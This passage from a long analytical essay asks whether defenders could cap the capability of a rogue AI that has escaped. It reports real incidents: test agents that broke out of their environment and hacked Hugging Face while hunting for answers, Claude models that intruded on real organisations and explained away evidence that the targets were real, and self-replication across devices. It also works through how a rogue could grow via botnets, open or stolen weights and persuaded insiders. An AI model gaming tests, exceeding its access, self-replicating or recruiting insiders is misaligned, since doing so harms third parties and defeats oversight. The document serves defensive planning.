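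Even a huge botnet would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a real botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, infected over two million devices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, compares their combined power to that of about 40 H100s. That is a quarter of the power of the twenty servers, so training the example model on it would take well over a thousand years. But at 15 boxes per copy, the same botnet could run 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would produce about 52,000 tokens a second at the speed that Anthropic measured. (华尔街见闻 gives 80,000, which would require each group of boxes to run about half as fast again.)

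A rogue AI forced onto small, scattered devices might become less capable than it was when it escaped. It would have to choose between running its best model on a few good servers and running a much weaker one in many more places. Defenders who can't remove a rogue could still gain a lot by pushing it towards the weaker model.

### What can improve while the model stays the same?

Hardware limits may keep a rogue from training a successor without keeping it at the level it had when it escaped. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. They wrote about the regulation of AI companies, where the worry is that a model may turn out to be more capable in use than in the developer's tests. The same worry applies to a cap. Several kinds of improvement would remain open to a rogue AI:

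| Source of improvement | Would blocking large training runs stop it? | What else could limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| More inference per task | No | The rogue's total compute |
| Better supporting software | No | Its skill at writing and testing software |
| New tools or data | No | Whoever controls the tools or data |
| Light fine-tuning | No | Memory, and the lack of good training examples |
| More copies | No | Clearing infected machines, checking customers |
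| A newer model | Not if someone else trains it | Security at AI companies, decisions about what to publish |

A model often does better with more inference, which lets it think for longer or try a problem many times. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In another case, a method for combining many attempts brought a 4-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.

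Repetition helps most when it is easy to tell whether an attempt has worked. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 6% of the time would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The real figure would usually be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Each failed attempt at something like a break-in also gives defenders a chance to notice.

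Extra thinking uses compute that a rogue could spend on other tasks. The twenty servers in the example produce about 1.3 billion tokens a day, enough for about 1,300 tasks of a million tokens each. If the rogue spends ten times as many tokens on each task, they can do only 130. The 15 TV boxes would take a month to do a single million-token task. Restricting inference compute therefore limits this kind of improvement, whereas banning large training runs does not.

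A rogue AI that can't train a successor could still become more capable through better software. The programs around a model, often called its scaffold, let it use tools, keep notes and divide work among several agents. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools for browsing and debugging code, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Building a good scaffold takes skill and some compute for testing, but others can easily copy a good design, so a rogue AI could use designs published long after its escape.

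In Anthropic's experiments, small models improved in this way without any training. When they left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The task was narrow and involved many technical details to remember, so notes may help less with tasks that require better judgement. Still, once one copy of the rogue works out a skill it lacked when it escaped, that skill may become routine.

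**New tools and data.** Goemans and colleagues use "asset gain" to mean the improvement from access to restricted material, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws and specialised hardware. They cite Davidson and colleagues (2023) for evidence that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. That figure is extreme, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that such gains are hard to judge when few people can see the material. A rogue AI would first have to get access to the material, and whoever guards it is responsible for preventing that.

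Most new information is not restricted, though. A model that escaped in December could read a scientific paper published in January. Its ability to understand papers would not have improved, but it would know something new. When defenders publish their discoveries, including reports on how they caught the rogue's other copies, the rogue can read them too.

**Light fine-tuning.** Suppose the rogue trains its existing 10-trillion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens of examples of one kind of task. By the formula above, this takes 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, which the twenty servers could do in less than six hours. Changing all the weights would need too much memory, but the rogue could leave them alone and train a small add-on instead. No plausible limit on large training runs would prevent a job of this size.

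More ambitious training soon becomes impractical. If the rogue used 500 billion tokens, only 1% of the original training data, the same servers would need more than three years. The effect of a cap depends on how much a rogue could improve through jobs between these two sizes. Goemans and colleagues note that since late 2024 companies have devoted increasing resources to post-training, the training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. If post-training needs huge amounts of compute, the cap is fairly secure. If someone finds a way to do it with little compute, the cap is less secure, because the rogue escaped with fully trained weights and doesn't need to repeat the compute-heavy training that produced them.

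Bailey notes that Anthropic didn't test whether a model could retrain itself. The hardest part of retraining may be finding good examples to learn from. A rogue can practise programming by running its code to see whether it works, but it has no such test for persuasion or long-term planning. Fine-tuning is also risky for the rogue, because teaching a model new tasks often makes it worse at old ones. Goemans and colleagues say that this problem, "catastrophic forgetting", is the reason most current models don't keep learning after their release. If researchers solve it, a capped rogue might learn from experience much as a person does, without a large training run.

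A rogue AI could make more copies of itself without training a successor. Zhou and Freeman think a self-copying AI on household devices would spread slowly, doubling its numbers every few days, but ten doublings would turn 1,000 infected devices into a million. To spread, it would have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. During the Mirai outbreak, providers that cut infected customers off from most of the internet and told them about the problem cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while 74% disappeared without such warnings. If defenders did as well against a botnet of two million TV boxes, 160,000 would remain infected, enough to run more than 10,000 copies of Gemma.

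Nobody has good measurements of how far all this could take a rogue model beyond its original level. Goemans and colleagues discuss the possibility that the base model will remain the main limit on performance. Simple tools also help less as models improve, because a better model can manage without them, but Goemans and colleagues think complex systems of agents may help better models more. That would favor defenders, whose newer models would get more out of the same software. It also means that a frontier model's capability at the time of its escape is uncertain, because its developer may never have seen it run with the best possible software and plenty of time to think. Defenders should plan for a rogue that becomes somewhat more capable in its first months, even if its weights never change.

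### Could a rogue replace itself with a newer model?

The most serious weakness of a cap is that a rogue AI doesn't have to train its own successor. It could download an open-weight model or get a stolen one, then switch models, as the agents Irregular observed did.

Suppose the best open-weight models are seven months behind the frontier, and a rogue escapes with the most capable model in the world. For about seven months, it would gain nothing by switching to an open-weight model. After that, it could adopt each new one as it came out and remain about seven months behind the frontier for as long as people kept publishing them. If time horizons kept growing at the rate METR found, the defenders' best models could do tasks about four times as long as those the rogue could do.

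In this case the lead remains but stops growing. The defenders also can't restore the cap by guarding their datacentres more closely, because the rogue is benefiting from other people's legal training. They would have to persuade or compel developers around the world not to publish models above a certain capability level. That is a much bigger demand than checking who rents large clusters, and many companies and governments would oppose it.

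Theft of a stronger model's weights could end the lead more abruptly. A company that had suffered one escape would presumably guard its next model better, but defenders would have to protect every frontier developer's weights for as long as the rogue survived. The rogue could also buy the weights if a human thief stole them and put them up for sale.

A newer model would be a different AI, though, and might not want what the old one wanted. If the rogue's aims come from its training, they would stay behind in the old weights. The new model might refuse to cooperate, or even report the rogue to the authorities. The rogue would face a version of the problem human developers have in getting AI systems to do what they intend. It could keep the old model in charge and use the new one as a tool, but then a weaker system would be supervising a stronger one. The new model's ordinary safeguards, however,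 may not be much of an obstacle. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that there is no robust way yet to stop people from removing the safeguards on open-weight models.

Switching models is easier if the AI's aims are written down outside the weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents made with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each agent consists of a few text files and sends its requests to a company's model over the internet, so copying the agent only requires copying the files. When the company releases a better model, the agent can use it immediately. Such an agent is only partly a rogue AI, because the company still controls the model and can refuse the agent's requests. But in the comments, the post's author expects such agents to run their own models as open ones improve, and the company could then no longer cut them off.

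Newer models also let a rogue AI do more with the hardware it already has. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster. It was about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months it was four hundredths of a cent.

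A rogue with a fixed set of machines would not get the full benefit, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, as in the figures from Pilz and colleagues, it accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. This leaves roughly a ninefold improvement from better models and software, so the twenty servers that began by running 300 agents might run 2,700 equally capable ones a year later. This is only a rough guide, because prices also reflect competition between companies. The rogue would also need access to efficient new models. If it had to keep its original model, it would get only the smaller gains from running the same weights more efficiently.

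An early forecast of rogue AI gave this kind of switch a central role. Ånestrand's *AI 2027* (2025) is an alternative version of the scenario of the same name by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Ånestrand's version, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a company publishes a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people release copies carelessly and others do so on purpose, often giving them money to get started. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. Most just try to earn money, and about 3% have destructive aims.

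These rogues are effectively capped. They can fine-tune themselves and improve their scaffolds, but they lack the compute for serious AI research and remain well behind the leading companies. In February 2027, China steals a frontier model called Agent-2 from an American company. Both countries use it for cyberattacks, and within about a month its weights have leaked to anyone with the hardware to run them. Agent-2 replaces most of the existing rogues, though none of them had to train it, and their number rises to about a million. No rogue in the story begins work on a successor of its own until October 2027, and the one that does is a far more capable system that has escaped from the same company.

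Events had not followed this timetable by early December 2026. There was no public evidence of a rogue population in the thousands, or of any frontier model taking its own weights beyond its developer's reach. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that no full "rogue replicator" existed yet, and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that their experiments did not show an AI spreading through commercial datacentres. However, agents had broken into other people's computers during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

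Ånestrand was more accurate about what models would be able to do. The scenario has an open-weight model capable of surviving on its own by mid-2026, and GLM-5.2 could spread a small model through an undefended network by October. That is still a long way from surviving while governments and companies try to shut it down. But a rogue AI that did survive could improve without waiting for a theft like that of Agent-2, because developers regularly publish new open-weight models.

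## What could a capped rogue still do through cyberattacks?

A cap should work better against cyberattacks than against anything else a rogue AI might do. Many break-ins depend on software flaws, and a flaw is useless to an attacker once every affected machine has the fix. A better model should be able to find nearly any flaw that a weaker one can. If defenders keep improving their AI, they could in principle fix every flaw that a capped rogue could find, and the rogue would never become good enough to find the rest. This argument is strongest if the cap holds completely and the rogue can't switch to a newer model.

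### What can a 2026 model do to real systems?

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a reasonable guide to the level at which a rogue AI might be capped. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% were still unpatched at the announcement, so Anthropic kept the details secret.

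Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Within about a month, these organisations had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

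Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Firefox is close to an ideal example for supporters of capping, because one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves. A rogue at the level of Mythos Preview would have 271 fewer flaws to exploit, and Mozilla can check each new version with a better model before releasing it.

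In 2026, models from two companies broke into organisations that were trying to keep attackers out, which takes more than finding flaws in code. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations.

The more serious case began with ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking skills. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They used previously unknown flaws to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, shared discoveries through their message board, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the solutions. Within days they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by then, but they kept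 going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

The agents took little given how much access they had. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials, but no evidence that anyone tampered with the models it hosts for the public. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. The incident did not affect OpenAI customer data. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services, but by late July it had found nothing else as severe.

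These losses were probably modest mainly because the agents were only looking for test answers. A rogue seeking money or disruption could have used the same access to steal from Hugging Face's customers or shut the site down. But the agents had the use of OpenAI's hardware, and those that did most of the damage used exceptionally large amounts of inference. A rogue running on a few rented servers couldn't carry out many attacks of this kind at once.

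OpenAI's security team didn't notice the activity until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face did better. Its AI-assisted detection flagged the intrusion, and its staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

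OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been assigned fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a malicious software package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

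Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, which its first review had missed, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as bad. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it now concluded that the models, one of which had deleted records, had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't an estimate of how often a rogue's attacks would succeed, because the models in nearly all of the other runs never went after a real organisation. The attacks took little skill, which matters more for capping. In the three original incidents, the models got in through weak passwords and other basic lapses, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Defenders with the world's best model for finding flaws in code can still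 be exposed to a rogue in this way, because a weak password isn't a flaw in the code.

### How many of the flaws have defenders fixed?

After a flaw is discovered, someone has to confirm and report it, a developer has to write and release a patch, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. These steps are slow, and some machines never get the patch. AI has made discovery much faster, but the later steps still depend largely on people.

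No public count covers everything that Mythos Preview and its users have found, since companies often fix their own products quietly. Anthropic does publish running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. They include flaws found by other Claude models as well. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

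| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

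Many more possible flaws had not reached the maintainers. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of these to be real, but "real" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals in November, so the comparison with May is only approximate.

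In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked the figures about five months into the project. Anthropic was then claiming 421 patches, but its detailed record listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Defenders may have fixed fewer flaws than Anthropic claims, but many of the remaining flaws may be less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest.

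The delay has little to do with a shortage of AI. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that presumably counts only flaws patched by then. Several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the wider problem in *Security Stagflation*: reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to deal with them has not grown, and some programmes that take in reports have closed.

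Companies can patch their own code much faster because they don't have to persuade anyone else to do the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this purpose, its business customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had counted by November, and the model was weaker than Mythos Preview.

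This backlog complicates the case for capping because the rogue might be a copy of the same model that the defenders used for their search. If so, a list of flaws that defenders have found but not fixed is also a rough list of what the rogue could find on its own. The two lists wouldn't match exactly, but separate searches do find some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that had already been patched before Anthropic reported them.

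### How long do machines stay exposed after a patch exists?

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but a device remains vulnerable until someone updates it.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives some idea of how long patching takes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the latest edition, which covers the year to October 2025, before the surge in software flaws found by AI. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to be using, down from 38%. For the first time in the report's 19 years, unpatched flaws were the most common way for attackers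 to get in.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses over a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon to show what happens after a flaw joins the government's list. After 28 days, 35% of the affected instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being fixed soon. Organisations fixed more than ever, but the number of instances had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Qualys sells automated patching, the remedy Abbasi recommends, though the same figures from another publisher would support a similar conclusion.

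When organisations install patches slowly, the defenders' lead can even help the rogue. Suppose the defenders' newest model finds a subtle flaw that the capped rogue would never have discovered. The developer releases a patch, and about 45 days later the details are published, under a policy Anthropic follows in line with industry convention. The rogue can then read about the flaw and attack any machine that still lacks the patch. If organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch, nearly half of such flaws might still be open somewhere when the details appear.

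Owners of industrial equipment are even slower to install patches. The computers that run factories, power stations and transport systems often can't be restarted without stopping the machinery, so their owners wait for a planned shutdown. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* examined more than 100,000 such devices connected to the internet and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) followed more than 10,000 for four years and found that the devices stayed online and unpatched, and that their number grew. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* found that the number of devices exposed to the internet had levelled off but was still "staggering".

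A worked example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the rogue has a fixed set of attacks that work on a million office computers and 100,000 industrial devices. The share of office computers still exposed halves every month, and the share of industrial devices halves every three years. After *t* months, the number of machines the rogue can reach is

1,000,000 × 2^(−*t*) + 100,000 × 2^(−*t*/36).

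| Time since the patch | Office computers exposed | Industrial devices exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1 month | 500,000 | 98,100 | 598,100 |
| 6 months | 15,600 | 89,100 | 104,700 |
| 1 year | 244 | 79,400 | 79,600 |
| 3 years | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

After a year, the rogue has lost 93% of its targets, but it can still reach 79% of the industrial devices, which now make up nearly all of its remaining targets. Defenders who looked only at averages might report that the typical machine was safe within weeks, even though most of the pumps and generators that were vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable a year later.

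The example also underestimates how many office computers stay exposed. If 9% of them never get the patch, like the long tail in Abbasi's data, about 90,000 will still be exposed after a year and the total will be about 170,000 instead of 80,000. People patch the easy machines first, and neglected ones may stay exposed until someone throws them away, so the number exposed doesn't keep halving at a constant rate as the example assumes.

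Losing 93% of its targets may not reduce the harm a rogue does by 93%, because it may still have more targets than it can attack. Suppose it has enough copies running to attack 1,000 machines a month, and after a year it still has far more targets than that. It can then keep attacking at the same rate. Until the rogue starts running out of targets, defenders would do more good by reducing the number of copies it can run, or by protecting the machines whose failure would hurt the most people.

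Dodson and colleagues set out to explain why the mass attacks on industrial equipment that researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had not happened. An exposed device may control nothing important, and turning access into physical damage can require detailed knowledge of the machinery, so this exposure does not mean that thousands of power stations are about to fail. But some of that safety may have come from criminals' lack of interest or expertise, and a rogue AI could be both interested and highly skilled.

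### Can attacks increase without any new capability?

There is some evidence that AI can make known cyberattack techniques more damaging by letting attackers use them against more victims. Help Net Security reports that attackers use AI at every stage of their work, including to carry out well-documented techniques on a larger scale.

The number of openings can also grow even if the attackers don't change. In the records Abbasi analysed, the number of instances still open 28 days after a flaw joined the government's list rose from 31 million to 184 million in four years. An attacker able to exploit only the flaws on that list would have had about six times as many openings by the end, though part of the increase may come from Qualys monitoring more machines.

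A cap wouldn't prevent either kind of growth, because it holds only the rogue's own capability fixed. The evidence doesn't test this cleanly, though, because an attack can use familiar methods and still depend on a model that is better than last year's at carrying them out, and the open-weight models available to criminals have been improving.

People ran the attacks that Verizon studied. They chose the victims, paid for the computing and found ways to spend what they stole. A rogue AI would have to do all of this alone or recruit people to help, while hiding from everyone trying to delete it. So we can't use the figures to estimate how much harm a rogue would do. We might even infer from them that one more attacker would make only a modest difference, since many people already use similar tools and a rogue with 300 agents would be competing with them for the same badly protected machines.

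But a rogue could be worse than criminals. Most criminals want money, and a hospital that never recovers can't pay them. They can also be arrested or scared off. A rogue with destructive aims might have no reason to hold back. An increase in ordinary cybercrime would also make the rogue harder to notice, because its attacks would look much the same as thousands of others.

Familiar methods are at least easier to defend against. Help Net Security quotes Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security, who thinks organisations with proven controls and prompt patching are better placed to disrupt these common attacks. Defenders can protect themselves now, without waiting for a new model, against a capped rogue that uses the same methods. They need to install patches, require more than a password to log in, and keep records that reveal intruders. Anthropic gives much the same advice and adds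 that these measures help even when a patch arrives late.

This advice is decades old, but many organisations still don't follow it. The Verizon report found that in half of cases, suppliers and other outside firms took close to eight months to fix weak passwords and badly set permissions. Better AI could make such work cheaper. But an organisation that has put off a simple change for eight months probably lacks time, money or someone whose job it is, more than it lacks intelligence.

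### Which standards of success does a cap meet here?

A cap probably meets the standard of no takeover if the rogue can use only cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained sweeping access, but the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials within days of discovering the break-in. To take over, a rogue would have to keep control of many governments' and companies' systems at once, against defenders who could make the same kinds of repairs and whose AI was improving. The main danger is that the rogue escapes the cap by using a cyberattack to steal a stronger model or take over a large computing cluster, so AI companies and datacentre owners need to be among the first to improve their security.

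Avoiding mass casualties is likely but much less certain. The companies involved have reported no deaths from the 2026 incidents described here, and Dodson and colleagues found that the long-predicted wave of industrial attacks had not yet arrived. But defenders fail this standard if the rogue succeeds even once, and slow patching gives it years to try on equipment whose failure could kill people. Replacing old controllers or disconnecting them from the internet shortens that period, but a cap doesn't.

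Neglected devices also make removal harder, by giving the rogue places to hide.

Capping looks most promising by the standard of declining harm, though the decline will probably not start immediately. Harm could easily rise in the first months, while the rogue makes more copies of itself and defenders work through a backlog of known flaws. After that, harm should fall for software like Firefox, where one well-equipped organisation finds the flaws, fixes them and delivers the updates. But a water company running twenty-year-old controllers might face as much danger from the rogue in the third year as in the first.

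## What could a capped rogue still do by persuading people?

A software fix protects every machine that installs it, but nothing similar exists for people. Someone who learns to recognise one scam may still fall for the next, and their neighbours learn nothing from it. Better AI might leave a capped rogue with less and less software to attack, but the rogue could still try to persuade billions of people.

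A rogue AI needs other people's help more than a human criminal does, because it has no body or legal identity. People can send it money, rent servers in their own names, do physical jobs, and argue that the authorities should leave it alone. It might get this help by changing the opinions of millions, defrauding individuals, recruiting accomplices, or forming long relationships with a few people who control something it wants. Most experiments on persuasion deal with political opinion, partly because researchers can't ethically talk people into crimes.

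### How much can one conversation change?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions 9.4 points further than in a control group. For the most effective combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

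Knowing personal details about the listener seems to help less than many people feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute debates against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. With these details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of winning greater agreement. The paper also reported that the details themselves made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected *p*-value is 0.07. In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points. A rogue could probably argue well without stealing personal data.

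Newer models persuade people better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared six frontier models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, in 18,978 conversations. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the debaters chose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
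|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This gives defenders another reason to push a rogue onto poor hardware. At the speed Anthropic measured on its 15 TV boxes, a 54-word reply would take about three minutes, about twice as long as the debaters took.

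These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the shift remained after a month. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. A rogue would have to keep talking to the public to keep public opinion on its side.

The rogue would have a harder time finding people willing to talk than getting enough computing power. A six-reply conversation at the AI's usual length takes about 2,400 tokens, so the twenty servers from the earlier example could produce around 550,000 conversations a day if the model did little thinking before it wrote. But the rogue would need to find that many people each day who would discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes without being paid. If it reached 1% of a country's population and moved each person 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by 0.13 points. Campaigners,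 advertisers and friends would also be competing for those people's attention.

### Would a stronger model persuade much better?

A cap prevents a lot of future harm if persuasion improves quickly with capability, but little if it levels off, because the rogue would then have escaped with most of the persuasive skill it would ever have.

The 2025 experiments suggest that persuasiveness grows slowly with training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 1.6 points, so stopping a rogue from training a successor with a hundred times the compute would prevent a gain of only about 3.2 points. Differences in post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

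A capped rogue could make some of these gains. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a small open-weight model write 12 replies at each turn and send the best one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger frontier model, without changing its weights. The method needed 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion, which would be hard for a rogue to collect. A rogue running scams could easily get a cruder measure by recording which victims paid.

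There is also evidence of faster growth. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics that found a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and concluded that recent gains in capability had made models substantially more persuasive. Their results for the minimum wage allow a rough comparison. The figures show how many more people took the AI's side than in a group that hadn't talked to it, in percentage points:

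| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) |

Measured against Grok 4, which took part in both tests, all three newer models improved, by between 1.5 and 4.8 points. Their raw scores hardly improved, but the November test was probably harder, since Grok 4 did worse in it and the models always had to argue against the participant's existing view. Chance may explain much of the improvement over Grok 4, and even the largest gain would be modest.

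A stronger hint comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. When arguing for the theory, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100. In a later experiment, Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2. The paper calls these effects broadly similar to GPT-4o's, but the largest is nearly double. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief instead, but that safeguard would not help against a rogue that had removed its safety training.

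So a cap probably denies a rogue AI some persuasive power, but leaves it with more than half of what a much stronger model would have in a short conversation. Campaigns that last for months may be different, because they depend on planning, memory and keeping a story consistent. A more capable model might be much better at these even if its individual messages were no more convincing.

### How much money could it take?

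The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-related fraud separately. Victims made 22,364 complaints and lost $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). This was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

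These losses show what people can do with existing models. A rogue would need only a tiny share of that money. At $1 an hour for each GPU, the twenty servers would cost $1.4 million a year. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, so taking that much from around 35 victims would pay for the servers for a year.

Personal details seem to matter more in email fraud than in political debate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a user study of fraudulent emails that AI wrote using information from people's public social media. Participants found the emails realistic and not very suspicious, and they tended to be less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. A fraudulent email may only have to look like an ordinary message from a colleague, without changing the reader's mind as a political argument must.

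Romance-baiting scams involve much longer deception, in which scammers befriend or court a victim for weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and found that 87% of staff worked on making contact and building trust, mostly by text, with rare video calls. The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners they thought were human, one of whom was an AI. The participants trusted the AI more, and complied with 46% of its requests compared with 18% of the human's. With so few people, those percentages are very uncertain, and exchanging friendly messages for a week is far from handing over one's savings. Still, the AI kept up the pretence for a week, and criminal groups were already using language models in real scams.

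A rogue could work just as patiently on someone who can give it more than savings. An engineer at a datacentre might give it access to a large cluster, and an employee of an AI company might copy a newer model's weights for it. Either would break the cap. Defenders therefore have to protect a fairly small number of people especially well, which is more practical than protecting everyone.

### Could it recruit people for serious crimes?

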